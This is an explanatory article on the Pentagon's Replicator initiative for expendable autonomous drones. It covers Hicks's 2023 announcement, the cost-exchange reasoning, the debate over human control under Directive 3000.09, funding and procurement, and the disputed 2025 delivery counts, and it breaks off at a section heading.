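# The Pentagon's Replicator initiative for cheap, expendable autonomous systems, 2023 to 2026

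## Why the Pentagon wanted thousands of cheap autonomous systems, and what Hicks announced in 2023

Replicator was a United States Department of Defense initiative to give American forces thousands of cheap, expendable autonomous machines to deter China. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, announced it on 28 August 2023 at an industry conference in Washington. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that she promised to field "multiple thousands" of "attritable autonomous systems" across "multiple domains" within 18 to 24 months, which made August 2025 the latest deadline. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, cites a former defense official who said that hundreds had been fielded by then.

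An attritable machine is one cheap enough that commanders accept a higher risk of losing it. It can be a single-use weapon or a reconnaissance drone that usually returns. The armed services never quite settled on the word. The War Zone (2023) noted that the Air Force had begun to say "affordable mass" instead, because "attritable" suggested it was more willing to lose aircraft than it might really be. "Autonomous" is an even broader term. An autonomous system carries out some tasks without continuous human control, from holding a course when the radio link drops to choosing what to attack. The Pentagon called the whole family ADA2, for "all-domain attritable autonomous".

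Hicks contrasted these machines with the aircraft carriers, bombers and other big platforms that American power has long relied on. She said the country still benefited from platforms that are "large, exquisite, expensive, and few", but that the military had been too slow to adopt ones that are "small, smart, cheap, and many".

Hicks had the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), the Pentagon office that brings commercial technology into the armed forces, coordinate the work. The main customer was US Indo-Pacific Command (INDOPACOM), the military command that would fight a war with China. Hicks wanted to overcome the "valley of death", the gap between a working prototype and production in quantity, where many military projects end. *Move Fast and Scale*, an insiders' history she wrote with her former speechwriter Aaron Sherman, describes several such valleys in the Pentagon's system and calls the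 one before large-scale production the most vexing.

### The case for mass

Hicks started from what she called China's biggest military advantage, "which is mass. More ships. More missiles. More people." She did not propose to match it ship for ship. Large warships take years to build, and a fleet with few of them gives Chinese missile crews only a few targets to hit.

The Congressional Research Service describes the alternative as spreading combat power over many inexpensive machines, so that losing any one of them costs little. An enemy also has to find, track and hit far more targets before the force stops working, and it may have to spend more to shoot down each machine than the machine was worth. Hicks added that cheap uncrewed systems put fewer people in the line of fire and that makers can update them much faster than crewed aircraft or ships.

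The point about spending is the one that a little arithmetic can test. The cost-exchange ratio is what a defender spends to stop a weapon, divided by what the weapon cost the attacker:

cost-exchange ratio = (interceptors fired per drone × price of one interceptor) ÷ price of the drone

In a fight over Taiwan, the American drone would count as the attacker and the Chinese warship shooting at it as the defender, regardless of which side started the war. Suppose the drone costs $100,000 and the ship fires two missiles at it, at $1 million each. The ratio is 2 × 1,000,000 ÷ 100,000, or 20. A thousand such drones would cost $100 million and draw $2 billion worth of missiles. These prices and all those in the table are illustrative. The table shows how quickly the result changes.

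| Case | Cost of stopping one drone | Price of the drone | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two $1 million missiles per drone | $2 million | $100,000 | 20 |
| Two cheap interceptor drones at $20,000 each | $40,000 | $100,000 | 0.4 |
| Gunfire, $5,000 of ammunition | $5,000 | $100,000 | 0.05 |
| Jamming that defeats the drone's radio link | close to zero | $100,000 | close to zero |
| Two $1 million missiles against a costly drone | $2 million | $2.5 million | 0.8 |

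So the argument holds only while drones stay cheap and the defender has no effective weapon cheaper than a missile. Neither is safe to assume. Guns have a short range, which helps the drone, but an opponent with a large electronics industry can also build jammers and small interceptors. The Congressional Research Service asks whether Replicator systems would have enough range for combat in the Indo-Pacific and whether they could cope with its weather. Systems that travel farther in worse conditions will generally cost more, and at some point they become too expensive to be attritable.

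The cost ratio also leaves out the value of what is being defended and the number of missiles available. A captain protecting a troopship will gladly fire a $1 million missile at a $100,000 drone, because the ship and the soldiers aboard are worth far more than either. The captain should worry about running out of interceptors, since warships carry a limited number and cannot easily reload at sea. A thousand drones that absorb two thousand missiles may therefore matter more because they empty the launchers than because of the money spent. This argument for drones holds even when the cost ratio is unfavorable, though jamming and guns weaken it as much as they weaken the cost argument.

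Deterrence also depends on what China's leaders believe. Hicks wanted them to wake up every day, consider the risks of aggression and conclude that "today is not the day". For the machines to affect that judgment, China's leaders had to know they existed, or at least believe they soon would. Yet Hicks said from the start that the Pentagon would be "cagey" about details, particularly towards China. Hicks and Sherman explain that the Pentagon compromised by announcing its general intent and timetable, which they thought had deterrent value in themselves, while keeping the specifics from Chinese intelligence. That was a reasonable trade, but it made deterrence depend heavily on meeting the timetable. If thousands of systems arrived late, Beijing would have seen little besides a missed public deadline.

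### Ukraine and the Taiwan Strait

The war in Ukraine made all this look less speculative. Pentagon officials said Replicator drew on lessons from the war, and the Congressional Research Service cites outside estimates that Ukraine was using as many as 10,000 low-cost attritable systems a month to offset Russia's larger forces. In her August speech, Hicks pointed to Starlink satellite internet, commercial satellite images and the Switchblade. The Switchblade is a loitering munition, a drone that carries a warhead, circles while its operator looks for a target, and destroys itself in the attack.

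Later fighting in Ukraine strengthened the case for large numbers of drones. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, estimates that drones carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides. It also reports that Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities in October 2025, compared with 222 cruise and ballistic missiles.

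The same paper is a good source on the limits of the evidence from Ukraine. Most drones there still depend on a continuous link to a human operator, and when jamming, terrain or distance cuts the link, most crash or drift off course. They also need many people to operate them. Each drone needs its own pilot, and a typical strike also takes someone to watch the sensors, an engineer for the payload and a commander to make the decision, so hitting one target with one small drone takes three to six people. Ukraine also uses its drones mostly over land and close to their operators, whereas a war over Taiwan would take place largely at sea, far from most American bases.

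INDOPACOM's idea for that war became known as "hellscape". Admiral Samuel Paparo, who took over the command in 2024, described it that June to the Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin. Once a Chinese invasion fleet set out across the roughly 100 miles of the Taiwan Strait, thousands of uncrewed submarines, boats and aircraft would surround it. Paparo wanted them to make the crossing miserable for about a month, to give American, Taiwanese and allied forces time to mount a full response.

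Expendable machines suit a delaying action like this one because the commander plans to lose most of them. The War Zone noted in 2023 that massive swarms of autonomous systems were a decisive factor in war games of a fight over the Taiwan Strait. But the plan works only if the machines are within range when the fleet sails. Short-range drones would have to be on Taiwan, on nearby islands or aboard ships before the fighting started, where Chinese missiles could hit them.

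### From "The Thing" to Replicator

Most public information about the plan's origin comes from Hicks and Sherman, who are describing their own work. By their account, Hicks had spent two years trying to fix the Pentagon's handling of new technology piece by piece. At a round table in California in April 2022, she realized that she was no longer hearing new complaints, only ones about old, well-known problems that nobody had fixed.

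In June 2023 Joy Shanaberger, Hicks's senior adviser for innovation, suggested that the Pentagon's leaders instead make one large bet that could produce results soon, and use it to push the wider system to change. She and Hicks worked on the idea largely alone for a few weeks. They first called it a "Trojan Horse" and then "The Thing".

Uncrewed systems were Hicks's early favourite for the bet. She had watched the armed services resist them for years. The Navy, for instance, had scaled back its planned carrier-based strike drone to a refuelling tanker during the 2010s. Chinese firms, above all DJI, dominated the commercial market for small drones and many of their parts, and a large American order might help domestic makers grow. INDOPACOM had also recently told Hicks and Admiral Christopher Grady, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, how it could use such machines, and had made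 them its top priority for DIU to speed up.

Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who had argued for years for large quantities of cheap precise weapons, helped the group judge whether existing and proposed budgets held enough nearly finished systems to fill the first year. That analysis shaped the target of "multiple thousands in multiple domains", which reflected both what the Pentagon could do in two years and what INDOPACOM needed. How the Pentagon weighed the two remains classified or unexplained. The Congressional Research Service later warned that the limited information could raise doubts about whether the Pentagon had adequately analysed the initiative's capabilities and costs.

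Hicks then announced the plan before anyone had selected any systems. She had seen other leaders' ideas watered down or delayed as they passed from office to office, and she wanted this one to be public before that could happen. The armed services had agreed to a charter for a steering group that would address one military gap at a time in 18-month sprints, but the charter did not include the choice of attritable autonomy or the name "Replicator". Sherman favoured the name partly for the devices in *Star Trek*. It was also meant to describe the method, which Hicks hoped the Pentagon could repeat for other kinds of equipment. The front offices of the service secretaries received the full speech on the evening of 27 August, and she gave it the next day. Hicks and Sherman compare the announcement to the letter in *The Hunt for Red October* that the captain sends to announce his defection, so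 that his officers cannot turn back.

The surprise kept anyone from stopping the announcement, but it also meant that the Pentagon had no answer yet when companies, reporters and members of Congress asked which systems it would buy. One venture capitalist told a reporter that the surprise felt like a "sucker punch".

Hicks had cut much of the detail from her August speech because it was running long, and she included it in another speech on 6 September at the Defense News Conference in Arlington, Virginia. The Department of Defense's *Hicks Discusses Replicator Initiative* (2023) quotes her as saying that Replicator was "not a new program of record", meaning a separate, established line in the defence budget. She also said that the Pentagon was creating no new bureaucracy and would ask for no new money in fiscal year 2024. It would use existing funds and the attention of senior leaders to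 push existing projects through. Officials presented the cheap systems as a supplement to carriers and fighter jets, not a substitute for them.

Hicks asked the audience to imagine floating solar-powered pods full of sensors, ground vehicles carrying supplies or scouting ahead of troops, satellites launched "scores at a time", and flocks of aircraft that troops could launch from land, ships or larger planes. Many of these would be unarmed. Most were far beyond what the Pentagon could field in two years, and reflected her hopes for ADA2 more than what the Pentagon would buy.

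A few days after the August speech, the military programme "Defense Review" on China Central Television, the state broadcaster, ran a segment titled "Pentagon Launches 'Replicator' Plan Against China". It showed a hologram of Hicks beside a newscaster in a virtual room overlooking the Pentagon. Hicks and Sherman describe the tone as by turns serious, hyperbolic and propagandistic, and took the segment as confirmation that Beijing was paying attention. The segment supports that conclusion, but it doesn't show whether Replicator changed any Chinese planner's thinking about an invasion.

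### Human control

The announcement also revived an older argument about how far militaries should let software make the decision to kill. The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy on this. The Pentagon first issued the directive in 2012, and Hicks approved the revision that took effect on 25 January 2023, seven months before she announced Replicator.

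The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by ...". Much of ADA2 falls outside this definition. A drone that navigates by itself and only takes pictures is an autonomous system but not an autonomous weapon, and a loitering munition whose operator picks the target counts as semi-autonomous. For weapons that meet the definition, senior officials must review them before development and again before deployment, in addition to normal testing, unless an exemption applies. The design must also allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, which does not require a person to approve each shot.

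"The directive does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Horowitz told reporters on its release, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The 2023 text also slightly widened the exemptions from senior review. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn pointed out to Breaking Defense that weapons defending an uncrewed vehicle no longer needed that review if a human supervised them and they fired at equipment, not people. Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the Pentagon was serious about having a process, but judged the directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks.

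Replicator's speed and scale sharpened these worries. Klare (2023), in *Pentagon Plans Mass Autonomous Weapons Deployment*, reported fears among arms-control and human-rights groups that a rushed deployment would cause humans to lose control of the battlefield and lead to unintended attacks on civilians. Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch objected on principle to "outsourcing killing to machines". Some in the industry also had doubts. Brett Darcey, a vice president at the drone maker Shield AI, said of the Air Force's planned combat drones that it was "dangerous" to design software for an aircraft that nobody had built yet.

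Hicks answered that the Pentagon would develop and field the systems in line with its "responsible and ethical approach" to AI, and that they would "empower our warfighters", not overpower them. Officials insisted that humans would always be in control, but experts consulted for the Associated Press article *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) expected faster data processing and communication between machines to reduce people to supervisors, especially in swarms. Missy Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot who directs a robotics centre at George Mason University, was less worried about the AI in use in 2023. She said it helped people to do their work and that none of it was "running around on its own".

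The experts' expectation seems the better guide to where Replicator's logic leads. At the Ukrainian rate of three to six people per drone, launching 2,000 drones at once would take 6,000 to 12,000 people. Jamming would also cut many of the drones' links to their operators, and Hicks had said in August that the systems should keep working with bandwidth "degraded, or denied". A weapon that loses its link either stops attacking or continues without human control. Commanders with thousands of armed drones in a jammed strait would therefore be under pressure to let them continue, whatever they would have preferred in peacetime. This doesn't mean the Pentagon planned to field such weapons under Replicator, and many of the machines would be unarmed. But outsiders could not check. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not tell Bajak whether any fully autonomous lethal weapon was under formal review, and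 DefenseScoop (2023) found that officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process.

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year after that. The Pentagon had already been loosening its limits on AI for months. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a new policy that suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models, and coercive measures in February and March against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons.

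Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona and a Marine Corps veteran, objected within a week. In a letter of 12 June to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks of a revision that shortened testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) also quotes his practical argument that hastily fielded weapons could hit American or allied troops. One such accident might lead a host country to withdraw the use of its bases, which gives an adversary a reason to try to cause one. Losing those bases would seriously weaken a strategy that depends on having short-range drones close to Taiwan.

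CSIS wants the revised directive to expand the definition of an autonomous weapon to include the software that assigns targets to hundreds of drones. In its paper, CSIS argues that the decision to strike is moving from the individual drone to that software. The 90-day period ended on 3 September 2026. As of early December there was no public sign of a revised directive, so the version Hicks approved is presumably still in force.

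## How systems were chosen, paid for and bought, 2023 to January 2025

After Hicks's announcement, the Pentagon took until December 2023 to draw up a first list of systems to buy, and Congress did not provide most of the first year's money until March 2024. That left about 17 months to sign contracts, build the machines and train people to use them before the deadline.

### Who chose the systems

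The armed services nominated systems and ran the contracts. Hicks could have given the whole job to a central office, as Robert Gates had done as defense secretary to get more surveillance over Iraq and Afghanistan quickly. But in July 2023 the Senate Appropriations Committee had objected to giving the Pentagon blanket authority to start projects outside the yearly budget, and it wanted the services to stay in charge of buying. Hicks and Sherman agreed because Replicator was also supposed to change the services' buying habits. A central office might have delivered the drones, but it would have left those habits as they were.

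Hicks and Admiral Grady chaired the Deputy's Innovation Steering Group, which met every quarter to choose systems and clear obstacles. Doug Beck, a former Apple executive who had taken over DIU that April, chaired a working group that met about once a month. Aditi Kumar, who joined DIU as Beck's deputy, briefed Congress and brought together the testers, budget officials and service staff who had to agree before anything could go ahead. Hicks called DIU the "engine room". It could get a quick decision from her or Grady, but the services still managed their own programmes.

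The steering group first met in late September 2023. Some service leaders wanted more market research before choosing any systems. One wanted a definition of "attritable" that would not conflict with the service's other plans. The commands responsible for the Middle East and Latin America brought lists of systems they had already tried and offered to test more.

The Defense Innovation Unit's *Implementing the Department of Defense Replicator Initiative to Accelerate All-Domain Attritable Autonomous* (2023) describes three steps. Officials worked with INDOPACOM to identify the missions it needed help with, asked the services to nominate existing projects that suited those missions, and then scored the nominations to decide which to speed up first. Hicks and Sherman say that such steps normally take one to two years, because each office waits for the one before it. A regional command confirms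 that it needs a system and sends a memo to the Joint Staff, which checks it and sends it to a service for another check. For Replicator, all three settled the matter on a secure call. Meanwhile, other teams estimated unit costs, checked how many machines each factory could make, and looked for existing contracts the Pentagon could use.

Hicks was cutting the time that paperwork spent waiting. She insisted that this was different from starting to build a fighter jet before its design is finished, a practice that has cost the Pentagon a lot of money. She approved the first batch, Replicator 1.1, shortly before Christmas, about three months after the first meeting. That was very fast by the Pentagon's standards, though comparing it with one to two years slightly overstates the time saved, because the services had already done much of the work on the nominated projects.

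### Greenwalt's objection

Bill Greenwalt, an acquisition specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, doubted that faster selection would be enough. On 19 October 2023 he told a House Armed Services subcommittee that the acquisition system was "simply not capable" of meeting the timetable, except in very limited circumstances and outside the normal rules.

Greenwalt's written testimony, *DOD's Replicator Program* (2023), breaks down how long it takes to get a mature technology into production. The military takes two to three years to approve a requirement, about three more to get the money into a budget, and almost two to choose a supplier. The supplier then needs 18 to 24 months to build a production line. These steps add up to roughly eight and a half to ten years.

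Replicator could speed up most of the buying process. Senior officials could approve a requirement in weeks, money could come from existing budget lines, and existing contracts or fast-track competitions could replace the long contest between suppliers. Building a production line was harder to speed up. A company that started building one when Congress approved the money in March 2024 would have finished between September 2025 and March 2026, after Replicator's deadline. The plan therefore depended on companies that already had a working line and could expand it.

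Some manufacturers apparently did expand their capacity. A defense official told reporters in May 2024 that the Pentagon had increased manufacturing capacity for the first batch "three-to-eight times", according to Federal Times' *Pentagon outlines systems funding for first batch of Replicator* (2024). The official gave no starting figure, so the resulting output is unclear. For example, a factory that went from five drones a month to 40 would have increased its output eightfold but would make only 680 in 17 months.

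Greenwalt also worried that Replicator's lack of new money gave the services bad incentives. A service might nominate a complicated project years from production in the hope of getting it funded, or keep quiet about a project that was ready for fear that it would miss the cut and lose its budget to one that made it.

### Where the money came from

Hicks gave the first public cost estimate in March 2024. It was $1 billion, split evenly between fiscal years 2024 and 2025, as Robertson reported in *Pentagon says $1 billion planned for first two years of Replicator* (2024). (A US fiscal year begins the previous October.) The Congressional Research Service divides the total into a $300 million reprogramming request, $200 million in fiscal 2024 appropriations and a $500 million request for fiscal 2025. Reprogramming means moving money that Congress approved for one purpose to another, and Congress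 must agree to moves above a set amount.

The total is right, but its first two parts, the $300 million request and the bill's $200 million, are probably mostly the same money. Four committees would normally have reviewed the reprogramming request that the Pentagon sent to Congress early in 2024. The appropriators instead cancelled the budget lines that the Pentagon had offered to give up, and put the money into the fiscal 2024 defence bill. The public text accompanying the bill mentioned "more than $200,000,000" for Replicator, which Hicks and Sherman say was below the real total. In May the Pentagon put the amount from the bill at about $300 million in a press release posted by U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Hicks Announces First Tranche of Replicator Capabilities* (2024). The remaining $200 million or so came from funds left over from earlier years and from smaller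 reprogramming requests, an official told reporters that month.

The Pentagon had originally expected to pay for much of the first year from the chosen systems' own lines in the fiscal 2024 budget, but Congress passed that budget six months late. Until then the Pentagon operated under continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that largely freeze spending on each budget line at the previous year's level. Such a freeze makes it difficult to turn a small order of drones into a very large one.

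The second year went worse. The Pentagon had requested $500 million for Replicator in fiscal 2025, keeping its location in the budget classified, but Congress never passed a regular defence budget. A continuing resolution covered the whole year, which Hicks and Sherman call unprecedented. In April 2025 Roger Wicker, the Republican chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote that Replicator had spent $500 million so far. That was half the planned sum, with less than five months to go.

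Congress nominally filled the funding gap with the large budget law that Trump signed on 4 July 2025. One item gave $500 million for "preventing delays in delivery of attritable autonomous military capabilities" and for speeding up ADA2 systems. Hicks and Sherman, who had left office by then, read it as a replacement for the missing fiscal 2025 money, and the amount and wording support that reading. The money could pay for later deliveries and keep factories working, but it became law only eight weeks before the end-of-August deadline, too late to add many machines by then.

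### The missiles that might have paid for it

Mike Gallagher, the Wisconsin Republican who chaired the October 2023 hearing, supported Replicator's aim but feared that the Pentagon would pay for it with money meant for long-range missiles, particularly the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile. He thought the Pentagon had too often taken money from those missiles for other priorities. Doing so again could have weakened the defence of Taiwan, because the missiles already existed and can sink invasion ships from far away.

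Hicks told reporters that November that the Pentagon would not take money from long-range weapons. She drew on what budget officials call "clean sources", accounts whose money was being spent too slowly to be used in full. Gallagher said after a classified briefing that Replicator was "moving in the right direction". The public can't check the full list of accounts, but the appropriators saw the Pentagon's list and took the money from the budget lines on it. That is better evidence than Hicks's assurance alone.

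### What the Pentagon bought

The Pentagon announced part of the first batch on 6 May 2024. It named only one system, the Switchblade 600, which the Army had put forward, according to Breaking Defense (2024). Hicks approved the second batch, Replicator 1.2, that summer, and the Pentagon announced part of it in November (U.S. Indo-Pacific Command, *Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks Announces Additional Replicator All-Domain Attritable Autonomous*, 2024).

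| System | Maker | Type | Batch | Confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switchblade 600 | AeroVironment | Loitering munition with an anti-tank warhead; flies for about 40 minutes | 1.1 | Pentagon, May 2024 |
| Altius-600 | Anduril | Loitering munition, for Marine Corps experiments and fielding | 1.2 | Pentagon, November 2024 |
| Ghost-X | Anduril | Small reconnaissance drone for Army companies | 1.2 | Pentagon, November 2024 |
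| C-100 | Performance Drone Works | Small reconnaissance drone for Army companies | 1.2 | Pentagon, November 2024 |
| Enterprise Test Vehicle | Prototypes from Anduril, Integrated Solutions for Systems, Leidos Dynetics and Zone 5 | Modular Air Force aircraft for trying out parts and weapons | 1.2 | Pentagon, November 2024 |
| Dive-LD | Anduril | Uncrewed submarine | Not confirmed | Press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service |
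| Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Sea drones and counter-drone systems | 1.1 | Categories only, May 2024 |
| Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Low-cost long-range strike weapons and sea drones | 1.2 | Categories only, November 2024 |

The flight time comes from TWZ's *Switchblade 600 Kamikaze Drone Is The First Named Replicator Program Weapon* (2024). The Pentagon gave no ranges or unit prices in its two announcements, so readers cannot calculate a cost-exchange ratio from them for any of these systems. It also did not name the makers of the sea drones and long-range weapons, the systems that would matter most in a fight across the Taiwan Strait. Most of the aircraft in the table are small ones that soldiers or marines would use on land.

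The Pentagon did describe its search for some of the sea drones. In January 2024 DIU opened a competition called PRIME for cheap boats that could travel hundreds of miles, wait for a target and intercept it. DIU used a commercial solutions opening, which lets companies pitch what they have and win a prototype contract without the usual long contest. More than a hundred companies applied, and the Pentagon expected to award several contracts that summer.

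For the second batch, Hicks began requiring whoever nominated a new system, usually a service, to find the money for it, though DIU paid for most of the initial competitions. She wanted the services to treat the systems as their own. The rule also discouraged them from nominating projects just to get someone else's money, which was one of Greenwalt's worries. It is unclear whether the $1 billion includes what the services spent under this rule.

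The Enterprise Test Vehicle seems to justify his other worry, about projects that were not ready. In November 2024 four companies were still supplying prototypes, and the Air Force and DIU planned to spend the next year developing and demonstrating versions of it, which would have taken them past August 2025. Yet according to the same announcement, the selected capabilities would reach the field by August 2025.

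The Pentagon also said it had considered more than 500 companies across both batches and awarded contracts to more than 30, three-quarters of them from outside the traditional defence industry. This was progress for a programme meant to widen the Pentagon's pool of suppliers, but the figures give little indication of how many drones those companies had made.

### Software to make the machines work together

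A reconnaissance drone from one company and an armed boat from another may use different radios, control stations and message formats. When the drone spots a landing ship, its operator then has to pass the position to the boat's operator, who types it in and sends the boat. If that takes ten minutes, a ship moving at 15 knots will have gone two and a half nautical miles. With hundreds of drones and boats, some ships would have ten boats chasing them and others none. Shared software can send the position straight to the nearest suitable boat and keep the rest for other targets.

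At the October 2023 hearing, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, said Replicator's biggest challenge was getting the vehicles, the command system and the networks between them to work together, and to keep working as commanders changed their tactics. The House Armed Services Committee's *Can It Work?* (2024), the record of the hearing, shows that he expected DIU to hand over the vehicles and leave the services to connect them, a job the Pentagon had rarely done well. He also argued that trying to match China's numbers was the wrong aim so close to China's coast, and that new combinations of machines would trouble Chinese planners more than sheer numbers, which made the software even more important.

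DIU took up at least the first point. One of its officers, Captain Alex Campbell, said in February 2024 that senior leaders wanted the second batch to focus on software as well as machines (Albon, *Pentagon's Replicator effort will focus on software next*, 2024). Hicks exempted the software from her rule that nominators had to pay. The exemption was sensible because the Army has much less reason to pay for connecting its drones to the Navy's boats than to buy drones for its own soldiers.

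In July 2024 DIU opened two competitions, which drew proposals from 251 companies. It announced seven winners on 20 November, according to C4ISRNet's *Pentagon picks programmers to connect its Replicator drone swarms* (2024).

Viasat, Aalyria, Higher Ground and IoT/AI were to work on communications under a project called ORIENT, which was meant to keep commanders in touch with the machines during enemy jamming. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils winners of Replicator software contracts* quotes the Defense Innovation Unit's plan to join long-distance links to local mesh networks, in which each machine passes on messages for its neighbours. If jamming cuts one drone's satellite link, its messages can still get out through another drone nearby. Oxford's *Viasat to provide advanced network orchestration for Defense Innovation Unit's Autonomous Systems* (2024) describes the system Viasat offered,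 which uses software to manage traffic across a network.

Anduril, L3Harris and Swarm Aero won contracts under the other project, Autonomous Collaborative Teaming (ACT), to supply software that automatically coordinates hundreds or thousands of machines. Anduril offered a version of its Lattice platform that it said would work without communications or satellite navigation, according to ASDNews' *DIU Selects Anduril to Enable Collaborative Autonomy for Replicator Systems* (2024).

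If such software works, it also reduces the number of operators needed. Washington Technology's *DIU orders software to drive massive drone swarms* (2024) quotes Anduril as saying that Lattice let one soldier in an Army test manage several aircraft that found and destroyed an air-defence site. This is the company's own account, and a test with a few of its own aircraft does not show that the software can manage thousands of machines from different makers. All seven companies received prototype contracts nine months before the deadline.

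### The dispute over secrecy

Greenwalt told Congress that firms would not invest in factories, workers and parts without a clear sign of demand and, above all, contracts. Keeping the choices secret from China could therefore cause months of delay, which Replicator's schedule did not allow for.

In December 2023 Hicks met technology executives in California for talks that were supposed to be off the record. At least three of them then complained anonymously to Politico, which called the plans "disorganized and confusing" in its headline. Christian Brose, an executive at Anduril, publicly told the critics to help or keep quiet. Brose was not neutral, as Anduril went on to win more of the publicly named Replicator work than any other company. The complaints arose partly because Hicks approved the first batch that same week and could not yet talk about it.

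The Pentagon argued for secrecy on the grounds that China would steal designs and prepare countermeasures if it knew which machines were coming and how many. Budget lines could also reveal this, so Congress agreed to publish only a rough total. The Pentagon privately briefed members of Congress and companies with security clearances, and in May 2024 officials counted 30 "engagements" with Congress, besides one-on-one meetings. It also checked each company's cyber defences before naming it, since Chinese hackers would presumably take an interest in any company it named.

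These are good reasons to hide quantities and technical details, but they don't explain all of the delay. DIU had no authority to classify information, so another Pentagon office had to write the rules on what Replicator staff could reveal, and did not finish until spring 2024. Hicks and Sherman admit that they should have foreseen this, and that giving the overall cost and funding plan earlier might have prevented some of the criticism. DIU wanted to name more systems than the Pentagon ever did, because private investors like to see orders.

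Secrecy also weakened deterrence. Hicks said in August 2024 that Chinese commentators had dismissed Replicator as "a fantasy". The Pentagon could not easily correct them without showing what it had.

### First deliveries

On 23 May 2024, less than a year after Replicator was announced, Hicks said that deliveries to military units had begun earlier that month. She did not say which system, how many or where, according to Breaking Defense's *First Replicator systems delivered to users, Hicks says* (2024). By August the first units had finished training and were operating Replicator systems in "multiple regions of the world", she said in a speech that Defense Daily covered in *First Units Using Initial Replicator Systems Now, As Hicks Seeks Congress’ ‘Trust’* (2024).

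In the same speech, Hicks said the Pentagon was on track to field multiple thousands of systems by the end of August 2025, according to Albon's *Pentagon begins awarding contracts for next round of Replicator* (2024). On 10 January 2025, ten days before leaving office, she said again that Replicator was "on track to meet our stated goal". The number of systems delivered was still secret, and Congress had not passed the budget meant to pay for the second half.

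## What had been delivered by the August 2025 deadline, and how it was judged

By the end of August 2025, the Pentagon had probably fielded hundreds of Replicator systems, not the "multiple thousands" Hicks had promised, and had thousands more on order. It has never published a count. The public figures come mainly from one former and one serving official, who spoke at separate events that month, and most later accounts repeat one of these figures.

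### Where the figures come from

T.S. Allen, an Army officer, joined Replicator in late 2023 and directed Replicator 1 at DIU until about June 2025. At a Brookings Institution panel on 21 August (transcript in *Replicator and Beyond*, 2025), he said that by the time he left, his team had delivered "hundreds of drones to war fighters" in operational forces, not just to "some exercise in Indiana". Thousands more, he said, were on contract and "still rolling off the assembly line". He called this "a win and sort of mission accomplished". The headline of Maher (2025), *Former Replicator-1 chief says 'mission accomplished' amid mass drone fielding deadline*, omitted the "sort of".

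The Congressional Research Service's figure almost certainly comes from Allen too. Its briefing attributes "only hundreds" to one unnamed former defense official and links to the page for the Brookings event. But Allen said "delivered" and was describing the situation in about June, whereas the briefing says "fielded" and applies the figure to the summer deadline. Responsible Statecraft's *DoD promised a 'swarm' of attack drones. We're still waiting* then attributed the number to the Congressional Research Service without mentioning that it came from one person. In November The Washington Times (2025) concluded that Replicator "seems to have fielded only hundreds". Its reporters had interviewed a dozen people, but they cited only the same briefing for the number. The agreement among these publications therefore rests mostly on Allen's statement.

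Sarah Pearson, DIU's director of commercial engagement, is a separate and in some ways better source, because she was still in her job and spoke on 28 August, exactly two years after Hicks's announcement. "We were able to field hundreds, not multiple 1,000s," she told reporters, according to Aviation Today. It is not entirely clear what she was counting. Aviation Today took her to mean only Switchblades, in which case the total for all Replicator systems would be higher. But the Army had said in 2024 that it would buy and field more than 1,000 Switchblade 600s over the following year, so even on that reading one of the main purchases was behind schedule.

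DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* mentions "several current and former defense officials" who suggested the number was in the hundreds, but it names only Allen and Pearson. The Pentagon would not confirm what either had said.

In written testimony to the Senate on 18 June 2025, which Hicks and Sherman quote, Hegseth said Replicator 1 had made "enormous strides toward delivering and fielding multiple thousands of unmanned systems", with thousands more planned in the next budget. The Washington Times (2025) reported the next day that, according to Hegseth, the programme had already fielded thousands. But his testimony claimed only progress towards that number, which is compatible with Allen's figure of hundreds.

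| Who gave the figure | When | What it counts | Figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hegseth | 18 June 2025 | Progress towards delivery and fielding | No completed total |
| Allen | 21 August 2025 | Systems delivered by about June | Hundreds |
| Allen | 21 August 2025 | Further systems on contract in about June | Thousands |
| Pearson | 28 August 2025 | Systems fielded, possibly only Switchblades | Hundreds |
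| One former official, probably Allen, cited by the Congressional Research Service | By September 2025 | Systems fielded by summer 2025 | Hundreds |

Pearson's remark makes it unlikely that the factories caught up over the summer. "Multiple thousands" means at least 2,000, so if makers had delivered fewer than 1,000 systems between May 2024 and June 2025, they would have needed to deliver more than 1,000 in the next two months or so. The main doubt is about the undisclosed sea drones and long-range weapons, because neither Pearson nor Allen said whether their figures included classified systems.

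The exact deadline matters much less, because a two-week difference would not have raised deliveries from hundreds of systems to thousands. The 24 months Hicks set in her speech ended on 28 August 2025, and she had also spoken of the end of that month. DefenseScoop put the initial delivery deadline at around mid-August.

Asked in June 2026 whether industry had delivered enough by the deadline, Hicks and Sherman wrote, "We cannot say for sure; if not, we cannot say why." They maintain that Replicator was on track when they left office in January 2025, and think it may have reached the target since the deadline. The first claim is hard to check without the delivery schedule. If most of the machines were due in the last few months, Replicator could have been on schedule in January with very few delivered.

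### "Mission accomplished" or a missed target

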